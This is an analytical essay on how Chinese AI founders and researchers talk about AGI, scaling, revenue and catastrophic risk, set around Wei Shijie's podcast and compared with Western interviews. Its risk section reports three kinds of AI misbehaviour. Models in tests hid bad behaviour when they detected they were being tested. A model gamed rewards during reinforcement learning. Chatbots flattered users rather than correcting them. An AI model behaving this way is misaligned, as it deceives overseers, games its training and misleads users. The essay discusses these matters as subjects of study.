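# Chinese AI founders on AGI and risk in Wei Shijie's podcast 商业漫谈Jane's talk

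## The podcast, its host and its AI guests

商业漫谈Jane's talk is a Chinese-language business podcast hosted by the journalist Wei Shijie (probably written 卫诗婕). The Chinese part of the title means roughly "informal talk about business". In long interviews like these, founders of Chinese AI companies can explain their views to a domestic audience in their own language. The interviews may therefore show whether these founders expect AI to match human ability across the board, and how much they worry about the harm it could do.

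Searches for the podcast found no episode list, show notes, transcript or edited article, so no episodes have been checked. The podcast's start date, platforms and usual episode length, Wei's earlier career and interviewing style, and the names of the AI guests are all unconfirmed. These gaps are not evidence of how often Wei has interviewed AI founders.

### Terms, and kinds of guest

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Speakers define it differently, so a founder's forecast means little without that founder's definition. Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, through misuse or loss of control.

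The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so a founder who uses it may be talking about data leaks or hacking rather than loss of control. Only the context shows which one the founder means.

What a guest's company does also matters, and silence about catastrophic risk is most informative when it comes from a model developer. A model developer trains its own large general-purpose models, so it has to decide how much effort to put into alignment and whether to make its models "open-weight", which means publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. An application company builds products mainly on models that others have trained, so its founder can reasonably regard alignment as the supplier's job and may never mention it. Robotics founders have to deal first with physical safety, such as a machine dropping something or hitting someone, which is a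 real but different concern. Investors may own part of the companies they talk about.

### Long interviews in Chinese technology media

*播客探路，看上去很美* (2026), a survey of the podcast industry by the business outlet 海克财经, dates the first Chinese audio podcast to 2004 and describes more than a decade of lukewarm interest. That changed with Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), an audio podcast app launched in 2020. AI is now a regular subject on the app. 海克财经 counted AI episodes from at least five established shows in May 2026 alone, including 硅谷101, 晚点聊LateTalk and 张小珺商业访谈录, with plays on Xiaoyuzhou ranging from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Wei's podcast is not among the five, which the outlet gave as examples rather than a full list.

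The third of those shows comes closest to a documented comparison. Its host, Zhang Xiaojun, is also a business journalist. On its page in StationLM's podcast directory, *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, the show describes itself as offering conversations of two to seven hours on AI, technology giants and venture capital. The directory lists 153 episodes. The comparison shows that a Chinese audience exists for very long, fairly technical interviews, but Wei's format can't be inferred from Zhang's.

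Video has since shifted the format towards celebrity. 环球网's *视频播客* cites more than 40 million video podcast users on the video site Bilibili in the first quarter of 2025 and 25.9 billion minutes of viewing, up more than 270% in a year. That is roughly ten hours per user over the quarter. Platforms have encouraged the trend. 极客公园's *对话小宇宙 kyth* (2026), a technology outlet's interview with Xiaoyuzhou's kyth, mentions that Bilibili set aside traffic worth 1 billion yuan to promote video podcasts and that Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has experimented with long conversations.

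Money explains much of the podcast boom. Yang Yi, co-founder of the podcast company JustPod, said in the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) feature *就是让不缺曝光的名人再次镀金* (2026) that 100,000 yuan an episode buys top-end production, excluding fees for the host and guest. A variety show costs far more. A long conversation also yields short clips that the platform can circulate separately. Episodes now usually run at least two hours, and four or five is not rare.

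The feature takes its title from a critic's complaint that video podcasts only add another layer of gilt to famous people who already had plenty of exposure. The complaint partly applies to founders, who often have a product to sell or a funding round to close. But a gentle interview can still be informative. Yang's example is Zhang Zetian, who started her show in January 2026 and was criticized for weak questions. In Yang's view, she mostly followed her guests' train of thought, which left them room to lead the conversation.

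Because the host follows the guests' lead, a founder who raises loss of control without prompting probably cares about it. But if a founder never mentions it, the reason could just as well be that nobody asked.

### What show notes leave out

Show notes are the written summary and timestamps that accompany an episode, and they are often the only part a reader can search. A topic's absence from them is weak evidence that it wasn't discussed. If a three-hour interview has fifteen timestamps, each covers twelve minutes on average, and a two-minute exchange about whether anyone could switch off a misbehaving system will probably go unmentioned under a heading such as "training the next model". Whoever writes the notes also chooses headings to attract listeners.

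Automatic summaries have a similar problem. The StationLM page for Zhang Xiaojun's show lists the design of vLLM (software for running language models efficiently) and the management of open-source projects among the top topics, based on an analysis of three of the show's 153 episodes. Someone who took the list for a summary of the whole show would think that Zhang mainly interviews engineers about software for running models.

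An edited article is better than show notes because it usually carries the guest's own words. However, an editor has cut and reordered those words, and may have dropped the digressions where a guest is most likely to make an unplanned remark about risk. Only a full transcript or the recording can support the claim that a guest never mentioned a subject. But if "AI safety" appears as a timestamp, the subject almost certainly came up, even if the heading doesn't show what the guest thinks about it.

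### Sponsors, platforms and censors

According to *Inside China's Exploding Podcast Market*, neither Xiaoyuzhou nor its rival Himalaya shares revenue with creators, so advertising is the only viable way for Chinese podcasters to earn money. In American podcasts, the host typically reads out a short message that listeners recognise as an ad. Chinese brands have spent a decade paying influencers on Douyin and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), and they expect the same treatment from podcasters, either a whole episode about the product or a mention that blends into the talk. One podcaster with a 15-minute morning news programme found this unworkable because she could not give the whole programme over to a single product.

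A long business interview has no such difficulty. A conversation with a founder is already about the founder's company, so paid and unpaid episodes could sound much alike, and a sponsor would have little reason to want twenty minutes on how its technology might go badly wrong. This is a reason to look for a sponsorship notice before reading much into a guest's optimism, but it is not evidence that any AI founder has paid to appear on Wei's podcast or any other. Video may make sponsorship more attractive, since brands like it because it can show their products, according to 环球网. A robot maker gains more from that than a company selling access to a language model.

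Recommendation is a less visible way for platforms to influence what people hear. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"; 李, 2025), a study that Fudan University researchers produced with Xiaoyuzhou's support, treats the app's "editors' picks" as a matter of curation and power. Its three case studies in the public value of podcasts cover AI, the American election and a reality show about marriage. Xiaoyuzhou's involvement calls for some caution about the study's flattering picture, but the choice of cases suggests that the platform is content to have AI among the subjects it showcases.

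Censors also try to control podcasts, as Jordan Schneider, host of the English-language podcast ChinaTalk, has discussed with the podcasters Enzo Chen and Caiwei Chen. But in *Using Podcasts to Speak a New Language*, the journalism scholar Fang (2023) introduced an interview with the podcaster Zhang Zhiqi by observing that, as the space for news reporting shrinks, podcasts and cultural journalism can take up issues that nobody can discuss directly. Podcasts can also cover some political topics. In May 2026 the video podcast 岛岛连线 had a guest from Taiwan discuss foreign leaders' visits to China, and 海克财经 reported more than 1.2 million plays on Bilibili alone.

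AI risk isn't necessarily one of the subjects people must discuss indirectly. That kind of pressure seems more likely to affect what a founder says about American export controls or the Chinese government's own use of AI than a forecast about AGI. A guest may be vague out of tact towards the authorities, but commercial caution or lack of interest would sound the same on the recording.

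## What the founders say about AGI, revenue and competition with the United States

The article aggregator traeai lists one episode of Wei's podcast, episode 71, dated 24 April 2026. The entry shows that the host's name is written 卫诗婕. The guest was Chen Long of Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. According to the title, the conversation is about intelligence in cars and robots and "Physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world through machines. The entry has no summary, so Chen's views on AGI, revenue and the United States remain unknown.

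All the statements below come from outside the podcast. They show which positions people in Chinese AI companies defend in public, and so what a guest might argue on the show, but they don't establish what anyone told Wei.

The richest source is AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and the Beijing model developer Zhipu held on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript. The speakers included Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of Zhipu; Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who came from OpenAI. Only Tang and Yang are founders. Lin and Yao worked for large companies with other income, so it was easier for them to be candid about a weak market.

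### What they mean by AGI

Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* is a translation of a conversation between Zhipu's CEO, Zhang Peng, and Fang Sanwen, founder of the investor platform Xueqiu. Zhang concedes that AGI has no authoritative definition, but says one common view is that AI becomes AGI when it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. A company that uses a behavioural test like this can work backwards from it to identify the abilities its models still lack. Zhang thinks AGI is probably achievable on any sensible definition and that the real question is how long it will take, but gives no date.

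Yun Yeyi, co-founder of the model developer MiniMax, prefers an economic test for AGI. According to 凤凰网's *全球GDP的1%，中国31岁女高管重新定义AGI* (1 September 2026), Yun told Bloomberg at a Goldman Sachs conference in Hong Kong that AI would roughly count as AGI once it could generate 1% of world GDP, or more than $1 trillion a year, by itself. The AI would have to plan the work, carry it out and evaluate the results, not just help people earn the money. Yun said this had already begun to appear.

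Lin took a more modest view at AGI-Next, saying that what people call AGI is about solving rare problems for people who have looked everywhere for help and found none.

The same system could pass one of these tests and fail another. A model might pass Lin's by solving thousands of obscure problems, yet earn almost nothing without human direction. A model might also match the average person at most intellectual work and still fall far short of Yun's trillion dollars, because companies take time to hand over work and regulators may not let them. Yun's test therefore partly measures adoption, which is in some tension with Yun's remark at the same event that MiniMax puts intelligence ahead of adoption.

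### Whether more computing power is enough

Nobody at AGI-Next argued that scaling had stopped working. They disagreed about what it still buys for the money.

Tang was the most doubtful. Tang said Zhipu would probably keep scaling, but that adding data and computing power to known methods is different from "scaling the unknown", or finding methods nobody has discovered yet. A company could increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100 and spend one or two billion (Tang named no currency) for very little improvement. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, still brought gains, but smaller ones than before. Tang proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the capability gained per unit of investment.

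Tang thinks current models are poor at combining sight, sound and touch, have weak memory, and don't go on learning as people do. Tang also wants models that can reflect on their own behaviour, and is open to the idea that they could become self-aware, which other researchers at the leading labs dispute. Tang was confident that a major new method would appear during 2026.

Yao saw no slowdown in AI, at least in products for businesses. Developers were making models larger in pretraining (the first, most expensive stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data) and then training them further on real tasks. This required no radical invention, and the models kept getting more useful. Yao also thought that AI had already begun to improve itself. The coding company Cursor was retraining its models every few hours on fresh user data, and by Yao's account Claude had written 95% of the code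 for Anthropic's own Claude project. Yao called this a gradual change and asked what a self-learning system would have to do before people believed an announcement of something bigger. Yao suggested that it might have to make money as a trader or solve a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve.

Tang and Yao disagree less than they seem to, because Tang is asking how much capability the next billion buys, while Yao is asking whether customers will pay for it. In Yao's example, an American earning $200,000 a year has ten tasks to do each day. A strong model handles eight or nine of them and a weaker one handles five or six. The weaker model's main drawback is that the user doesn't know which tasks it got right and has to check them all. The strong model can therefore be worth $200 a month when a weaker one sells for $20 or $50. Even a small, expensive gain in capability may pay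 for itself if customers value their time as highly as the person in Yao's example does.

Moonshot's answer is to get more from each unit of data and computing power. Yang described a training method that doubled what the model learned from the same amount of text, and a new architecture that runs six to ten times faster on long tasks. Yang also defended the pursuit of AGI in grander terms than anyone else at the summit, saying that abandoning it would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilization.

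Zhang's account suggests that the main bottleneck may keep changing, so a founder who tells Wei that it is computing power may be right only for that year. Researchers first thought that algorithms were the obstacle, then worried that the internet would run out of data, and then that there weren't enough chips. Some now blame algorithms again.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Lin and Tang both expect AI to enter the physical world. Lin thinks a computer is too simple an environment, and says even AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, hasn't directly transformed drug development because somebody still has to run the experiments. Lin would like AI to direct robots in laboratories, and expected the next three to five years to be interesting in this area. Tang thinks AI has to complete long tasks on phones and computers, well enough to do a whole job, before it can move into the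 physical world.

The robotics founder Li Tianyu runs 源策未来, which began in March 2026 with a team drawn mainly from the research group of Li's doctoral supervisor. The company is developing a general "brain" for humanoid robots that would use the whole body, for instance to kneel halfway and pick something off the floor, or to push a door with a shoulder when both hands are full. Most competitors begin with two arms on a wheeled base, which is more stable and easier to sell. Li is betting that if humanoids are the final form, developers should design the intelligence for legs from the start. 顾 (2026) points out in *一个98年具身CEO的自白* that nobody has proved this premise.

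Li admits that the humanoid route will take longer to make money, and that a truly general robot brain may need another five to eight years. Li also doubts that robotics will necessarily have a "ChatGPT moment". The five-to-eight-year forecast is about robots, not AGI.

Judging by its title, Chen's episode also belongs to this side of the debate. But Xiaomi would want smarter cars and robots whether or not they led to AGI, so enthusiasm for Physical AI would be weak evidence of Chen's view of AGI.

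### Products first

None of the model developers here takes a third possible position, that AGI is too vague or distant to guide a company and that companies should focus on products and revenue instead. Zhang accepts that the term is vague, but chooses a definition and keeps the goal.

Investors come much closer. 网易's *中国 AI 投资人* (2026) reposts interviews, first published in May 2025, in which the startup publication Founder Park talked to more than ten investment firms. One investor said that models were not a business for venture capitalists, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable open-weight models, had already taught everyone how to make them. Another said that an AI product with 10,000 paying users was a top product. The summary includes advice against founding a company to pursue a "new paradigm". The investors were looking for application companies to fund, and the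 interviews appeared eight months before AGI-Next, so their opinions may have changed since.

The frequent claim that Chinese companies believe in AGI less than American ones do looks wrong, or at least too broad, when applied to model developers. Zhang says that AGI has been Zhipu's goal since the day it was founded. That is easy to say, especially at a summit with AGI in its name, but some of these people also gave up other work to pursue it. Tang's laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks, which learn from connections between things, but in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, it suspended that work to concentrate on large models. Zhang remembers it a little differently, saying that GPT-3 convinced the team in 2020 that the field was at a turning point. On either account, they committed themselves before there was much of a market.

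The claim is more accurate for investors and application companies. Listeners would think Chinese founders care little about AGI if a podcast interviewed mostly those people, and the opposite if it interviewed mostly model developers.

### Paying for research before the revenue arrives

Chinese model developers must fund very expensive research in a market where businesses are reluctant to buy software. Yao said that companies still build many productivity products in the United States because customers there will pay more, and that many Chinese teams go abroad because building such products purely within China is very difficult.

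MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told 环球时报, the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*, that the company settled three principles on its first day: serve users directly, be international and let technology lead. It had about 400 employees, 73.8% of them in research and development. At Fudan University's Shanghai Forum, a speaker from a general-purpose model business, possibly MiniMax, compared such a model to Coca-Cola because both are rare cases of one unchanged product that serves the whole world. The speaker said that Coca-Cola has to worry about distribution, while a single model can work in over 200 languages and is very easy to scale.

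The comparison with Coca-Cola leaves out the cost of serving each customer. A language model uses computing power every time someone asks it a question. Unlike Coca-Cola, which can keep the same recipe, the developer also has to keep training new versions to hold on to customers who want the best.

Yun said MiniMax was aiming for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions and similar income) by the end of 2026, and was increasingly confident of reaching it. The target is about a thousandth of Yun's threshold for AGI, but the two figures measure different things. Most of what customers pay MiniMax for today presumably involves people directing the AI, which Yun's definition excludes. The company could therefore hit its target without moving measurably towards AGI as Yun defines it.

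A developer with revenue of that size still needs investors. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported on 2 June that MiniMax was preparing to list on the mainland only months after its Hong Kong debut, and that Zhipu was pursuing a similar plan. Both wanted long-term access to public markets to help cover the costs of computing power, training and expansion abroad. A startup can evidently fund research ahead of its revenue for some years, but whether it can do so until AGI depends on the patience of its shareholders, to whom listed companies must report regularly.

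Li Tianyu's company plans to spend heavily long before it has a product to sell. According to 顾, founders with Li's academic background can often raise more than 100 million yuan in a first round without a demonstration. But five to eight years is more than long enough for a startup to fail. Li accepts the risk because a student with a few chips and a small dataset can't find out whether scaling works. That takes industrial quantities of data, computing power and robots, which Li thinks universities can hardly supply.

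### Zhipu: do the goal and the business fit?

The founders' statements about AGI are easiest to compare with what their companies sell in the case of Zhipu. Zhang's approach calls for models that keep getting closer to human performance across many kinds of task. In the same interview, Zhang rejects separate specialist models for fields such as medicine, and argues that a developer with good specialist data can add it to the general model, which then often does better than the specialist one.

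Zhipu's early business fitted this poorly. The company, known abroad as Z.ai, sold largely to the state. AI Proem, a newsletter that interviewed Zixuan Li of Zhipu, describes a turn away from infrastructure projects for state-owned enterprises. Such projects often involve installing software on the customer's own machines and adapting it for each customer. They bring in money, but each new contract takes more engineers, and little of the work improves the next model.

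Zhipu now puts its GLM models at the centre of its business and sells a coding plan instead of charging by the token (the small unit of text that a model processes). Complaints from coding users have also helped its researchers see what to fix. Tang told AGI-Next that GLM-4.5, a model that combined coding, reasoning and the ability to act as an agent, performed well on release, but users who asked it to write a version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* found the result full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which a computer can check whether the code works, and used them for reinforcement learning.

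Zhipu's weak point is price. Zixuan Li's rule was "If Anthropic charges $200, we charge 200 yuan", about a seventh as much. Zhipu was also competing against MiniMax and Moonshot with fewer chips and less cash. Low prices attract the users whose failed requests improve the model, but serving them uses computing power that could have gone into research. Zixuan Li describes AGI as self-learning agents on a person's phone, which resembles a product and is the third description of AGI from within Zhipu.

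Zhipu's AGI goal fits its business more closely than it did when the company depended on state contracts. But coding alone won't get a model to the average human level in everything. Coding customers aren't asking for several of the abilities Tang lists as missing, so the research on memory and the senses will need other funding.

### Chips, open weights and talent

At AGI-Next, moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Yao thought the chances were quite high. Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic.

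Lin's reason was that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and American labs put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. At Qwen, meeting existing commitments used up most of the computing power. Yao agreed that chips could decide the matter if computing power turns out to be the final bottleneck, and singled out lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which China has struggled to make at the most advanced level. China's advantages were electricity and infrastructure. The new methods Tang hoped for might make computing power less of a bottleneck.

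Scarcity can also force inventions that a rich company has no reason to attempt. Lin hoped that Chinese companies might design models and chips together, and admitted missing one chance already. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked whether models would still use the Transformer, the dominant design for language models, in three years, because a new chip took that long to produce. Lin replied that it wasn't even certain who would still be at Alibaba by then. The Transformer did remain in use, and Lin regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

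Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, but Tang warned against reading too much into that. Most leading American models are closed, so success among open models can make Chinese developers feel good while the real gap stays the same or even widens. Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model. The podcast 硅谷101's article *对话叶奇意* (29 July 2026) reports that K3 approached or even beat some of the best closed American models on certain benchmarks. That result weakens Tang's point considerably, though it doesn't cover the models that American labs keep for their own use.

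Releasing models openly can help a company commercially by showing it what customers want and where its models fail. Lin recalled that Qwen published a very small model partly so that students without many chips could finish their degrees, and phone makers then asked for a slightly larger one. Users later found that an image-editing model shifted the rest of a picture when it removed a person, a fault Lin's team would never have thought of. Alibaba can afford to give models away because it also sells cloud computing. A smaller developer gets the same kind of feedback but needs another source of revenue.

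Yao thought people's appetite for risk mattered more than chips or the business market. He said Chinese researchers quickly reproduce and improve a method once someone has shown it works, but few will spend years on a problem that may have no solution, such as long-term memory. Asked which company would lead the next major change of method, Yao named OpenAI. Tang was more hopeful about younger researchers and suggested that the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for real innovation.

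This caution is hard to separate from the shortage of chips. A team that needs nearly all its computing power for customers can't run many experiments that will probably fail, however bold its researchers are. Yao also attributes some of the difference to timing, since OpenAI began this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese teams followed in 2023. If Lin is right about where Qwen's chips go, a larger supply would fairly quickly change some of what Yao calls culture.

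## How often safety and catastrophic risk come up, compared with Western interviews

How often Wei's AI guests talk about catastrophic risk is unknown because no transcript is available. The only known AI guest, Chen Long of Xiaomi, came to discuss cars and robots, so a question about safety would most naturally be about crashes. Interviews on other Chinese shows allow a rougher comparison with Western ones, and they suggest that how often risk comes up may depend less on the founder's nationality than on what the host asks and what the company sells.

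### What a count would need

If ten randomly chosen AI episodes contained no mention of catastrophic risk, up to about 26% of all the podcast's AI episodes could still contain one, at 95% confidence. If the true share is p, the chance of drawing ten episodes without a mention is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. With thirty randomly chosen episodes and no mention, the limit would fall to about 10%. The limit is also somewhat lower if the podcast has few AI episodes. If it had only thirty, and ten chosen at random contained no mention, up to six of the thirty (20%) could still contain one.

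Comparing two podcasts is harder still. If none of ten Chinese episodes mentioned the subject, at least five of ten Western ones would have to mention it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

All this assumes a random sample, which episodes with transcripts are not. People tend to transcribe interviews with famous guests, so heads of model developers are probably overrepresented. Those guests may talk about risk more than others do, though editors may also cut those passages. The bias could run in either direction, and a larger sample of transcribed episodes wouldn't remove it.

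Keyword searches could also miss relevant passages because of transcription errors. In the machine transcript of a February 2026 episode of the podcast 十字路口Crossing, "Anthropic" became "Anthropathy", what was evidently "safety team" became "CFT team", and parts of the Chinese conversation became meaningless English. Other search hits would have nothing to do with dangerous AI. In ChinaTalk's translation of the AGI-Next summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent complains that Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", by which he means problems that probably have a solution. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm with its own AI podcast, describes the mathematics company Harmonic as working towards verifying "safety-critical software".

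To compare how often risk comes up, someone has to read or listen to each episode and sort the mentions by type. Catastrophic risk should be counted separately from unreliable products, compliance with content or privacy rules, effects on jobs and society, and everyday misuse such as fraud. They should also note who raised the subject and how long the exchange lasted, since otherwise a host's passing reference would count the same as a ten-minute argument.

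### Risk on other Chinese shows

The fullest discussion of safety in the Chinese interviews comes from Tu Jinhao, who isn't a founder. He was 18 when he appeared on 十字路口Crossing, and had been an intern at DeepSeek when it released its R1 reasoning model. Tu disagreed with classmates who saw no need to worry about AI safety because models have no will of their own. He expected future models to need judgement of their own, and therefore values. He was alarmed that models in Anthropic's tests hid bad behaviour once they detected that they were being tested, an early form of the loss-of-control problem.

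The host then asked whether Chinese or foreign companies were doing more about this. Tu said foreign companies were, but mainly Anthropic, with some work at what seems to be Google DeepMind. Chinese companies, Tu said, were still catching up and used all their computing power for training, which left none for safety experiments. Tu also brought up lawsuits over teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with ChatGPT. The safety discussion fills roughly a tenth of the transcript of a 30-minute episode, and the host ended it by saying they hoped to return to the subject.

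Tu's answer about computing power is the impression of one former intern, though StationLM's automatic summary of the episode presents it as a general finding about Chinese AI companies. It fits Lin Junyang's complaint at AGI-Next that Qwen's existing commitments used up most of its chips, but Lin was explaining why little was left for research of any kind.

Founders of application companies talk about more immediate problems. In July 2026 the host of a video podcast from the business outlet 第一财经 asked Ru Yi, whose company makes AI glasses that remember what the wearer sees and hears, how he would keep that data secure. In 第一财经's *对话李未可茹忆* (2026), Ru said that the company encrypts users' data, doesn't train on it and deletes it from its servers after processing, and that the camera is a separate magnetic module the wearer can take off. He added that the company's model had been registered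 with the state from the first day, and that he was helping the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, to draw up privacy standards. This is a good answer for a product interview, but it covers only privacy and compliance.

Jobs came up when Li Kaiwen, a film director who founded the video-editing company ChatCut, appeared on 十字路口Crossing. Li couldn't see AI ever fully replacing a person in editing, which he regards as an interaction between people. He would rather have an AI that gets 80% of the way and lets a person change the result than one that gets 90% of the way but doesn't allow changes. His concern is who decides the final edit, rather than human control of AI as a safety issue.

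For investors, risk mostly means losing money. Zhu Xiaohu, an early backer of the ride-hailing company Didi, answered several questions about a possible AI bubble in 饶富英's *对话朱啸虎* (2026). He saw bubbles in some companies but not in the industry as a whole, and he expected those bubbles to burst when revenue growth slowed. Themes on What's Next|科技早知道, another Chinese podcast, included doubts about near-term returns and the danger that research-focused startups would lose out to richer rivals.

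Two founders of model developers came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk at AGI-Next. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI acknowledged that people are afraid of AGI, but only to argue that fear must not stop progress. He was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his own company's model. In a count of how often risk comes up, it would be more accurate to record this as dismissing risk as a reason to stop than simply as a mention.

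Tang Jie of Zhipu said more about this but did not treat it as dangerous. He imagined AI that could explain why it had produced something and what its goals were, and that might one day be conscious. He saw self-explanation as another human ability that models still had to learn. He also described how a computer's storage, programming and search could combine into "superintelligence" that exceeds people in certain areas. A safety researcher would want to know whether the system's account of its own goals was true, especially after the tests that worried Tu.

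### Western interviews

Western founders of application companies don't sound very different. Dara Ladjevardian's company Delphi builds "digital minds", AI versions of people that can answer questions on their behalf. Sequoia Capital's *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian*, a description of his interview, covers training new staff, selling expertise around the clock and the prospect of wide adoption in 2026. It also includes a reassurance that the product won't replace human connection, much as Li Kaiwen said that AI wouldn't replace editors. Catastrophic risk isn't among the topics, either there or in Sequoia's descriptions of earlier episodes with OpenAI researchers, Harmonic's founders and Nvidia's Jim Fan. These summaries are promotional and have the weaknesses of show notes, but they come from an investor's podcast, much as Zhu's interview comes from a business column, and the emphasis is similar.

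On Lenny's Podcast (2025), an American show about building products, the host brought up Edwin Chen's criticism that the leading labs were pushing AGI in the wrong direction. Chen, founder of the data company Surge AI, described spending half an hour improving an email with Claude before realising that the email didn't matter. He asked whether people want a model that keeps suggesting changes or one that tells them to stop and send it. This is a question about alignment, since it concerns a model's objective, but the harm is wasted time. Tu similarly complained that ChatGPT was too flattering to correct his mistakes.

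Heads of leading AI companies are a better match for Yang and Tang. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer listed safety among the motives people had attributed to OpenAI over the years, then asked instead for Altman's personal reason for starting the company. Altman began his answer with what building AGI could do. This counts as a mention of safety, but the host raised it and it lasted no more than a sentence.

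Lex Fridman's podcast has a reputation for big questions about AI, but the topics also depend on the guest. When Jensen Huang of Nvidia appeared in March 2026, his most quoted claim was that AGI had already arrived, which Jay (2026) reported for a Chinese technology outlet in *Jensen Huang's outrageous statement*. According to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial site, the conversation lasted more than two hours and covered scaling, electricity, Nvidia's future and AI's effects on society. Huang predicted that instead of causing unemployment, AI would increase the number of programmers from 30 million to a billion. Both reports were written for readers interested in technology and markets, so they may have left out an exchange about catastrophic risk. But Huang sells the chips, so one would expect him to want to discuss growth and jobs.

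How much safety comes up in an interview can depend on the company, as two episodes of a podcast from Stanford's business school show. The podcast published an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 18 June 2026 and one with Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, eleven days later. The summary of Amodei's interview mentions "radical responsibility" for AI safety. The summary of Hassabis's mentions AlphaFold and his belief that AGI is near, but not safety. Yet in 2023 Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a short summary, Chinese or Western, is weak evidence of how much a speaker cares about risk.

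The guest whose summary does mention safety comes from Anthropic, the company Tu singled out. This may also be a sign that much of the Western talk about catastrophic risk comes from one or two companies. If so, a comparison of Chinese and Western founders will mostly measure how many Anthropic interviews are in the Western sample. Leaving Anthropic out would also be unfair, since it is among the most important companies in the field, so it makes sense to report the result both with and without it.

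The choice of host can also skew the comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, often questions heads of AI companies in detail about how they would control very capable systems. Comparing his interviews with a Chinese business show would mix differences between programmes with differences between countries. It would be fairer to compare Patel's interviews with Chinese interviews by a host with similar interests, and Wei's business interviews with Stratechery or Lenny's Podcast.

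The comparison also depends on when the interviews took place, because Western discussion of safety changed late in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. An American founder interviewed in December would very likely be asked about delays, so comparing that founder with a Chinese one interviewed in April, or with anyone who spoke at AGI-Next in January, would be unfair.

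### Why a Chinese founder might say little about risk

Ignorance of the Western debate is unlikely to explain the difference. Asterisk's *The China Tech Canon* quotes an American podcast host as saying that Chinese founders and investors study the West "to a nauseating degree" and listen to all the podcasts. That is an exaggeration, but anyone who follows American AI companies even moderately closely will have come across the argument about catastrophic risk.

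Weak belief in AGI doesn't explain much either, at least for committed model developers such as Tang and Yang. Huang thinks AGI is already here and talks about jobs. People can evidently believe in very powerful AI without thinking it very dangerous, so a founder's optimism about AGI is a poor predictor of whether risk will come up.

The host's questions are a better supported explanation for how often safety comes up. Tu's host asked about safety and got a long answer. Ru's host asked about data and got an answer about data, while Zhu's host asked about bubbles. At AGI-Next, the moderator asked whether a Chinese company could lead the world, which gave Yao little reason to mention safety. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* lists three obstacles from his answer, and safety isn't among them. These are only a few cases, and hosts also choose questions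 to suit their guests, so we can't tell from them what Yao or Zhu would have said if asked about loss of control.

Wei is well prepared to ask about safety. *从深度报道到长访谈* (wiwi, 2026), an article on journalists who have moved into podcasting, describes her as a former investigative and feature writer who later edited a technology publication. It calls her show 漫谈 Light the Star, probably a newer name for the same podcast. wiwi argues that the scarce skill in a long interview is noticing when a guest is avoiding something and bringing grand claims back to facts. A host with that skill should press a founder who says only that the company "attaches great importance to safety." But an audience that comes for business stories may give Wei little reason to spend ten minutes on the subject.

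A company's distance from frontier research also seems to matter. Application founders such as Li Kaiwen and Ladjevardian can leave alignment to their model suppliers, whichever country they work in. Researchers who train models encounter small versions of the problem. Olive Song of MiniMax said on The Cognitive Revolution, an American podcast, that during reinforcement learning a model "tries its best to hack a lot of things", meaning that it looks for ways to collect the reward without doing the task properly. Safety researchers worry about what a much more capable system would do if it behaved the same way. An engineer can see this behavior as simply a bug that makes the next model worse, which may be why a Chinese researcher can describe an alignment problem openly without using the word "alignment".

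Political caution is harder to test as an explanation. Tu said on a Chinese podcast that Chinese companies do less about safety than Anthropic, and the host welcomed the discussion, so the subject is not forbidden. But Tu was a student at an American university with no company to protect. A founder who depends on the regulator's goodwill has more to lose, particularly if the host then asks what the government should do about safety.

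Some founders may instead think of safety as the state's job. Ru's answer partly fits this view, because he cited registration and work with the regulator as evidence that users could trust him. But he was talking about privacy, and a founder can rely on the state to set privacy rules without expecting it to keep a superhuman system under control. At AGI-Next, when Tang discussed the government's role, he wanted it to ease the pressure on startups and make competition with large companies fairer.

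Tak Lo, who runs an AI investment fund, offers a cultural explanation. In asiabits' *He Left the US Army to Build Asia's First AI Fund* (2026), he contrasts an American picture of AI as Armageddon with a Chinese picture of AI as productivity. Yang's speech fits this contrast, but Tu's and Huang's interviews don't. The contrast may fairly describe what many business people say in public, but it doesn't explain why they say it.

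Tu's explanation, the shortage of computing power, better explains why companies do little safety research than why founders rarely discuss safety. Testing whether a model hides bad behaviour takes chips and staff, and a company that is struggling to serve its customers may well put it off. Mentioning the problem in a three-hour interview requires neither. But a founder who has done no such research may avoid the subject because the obvious follow-up question is what the company is doing about it.

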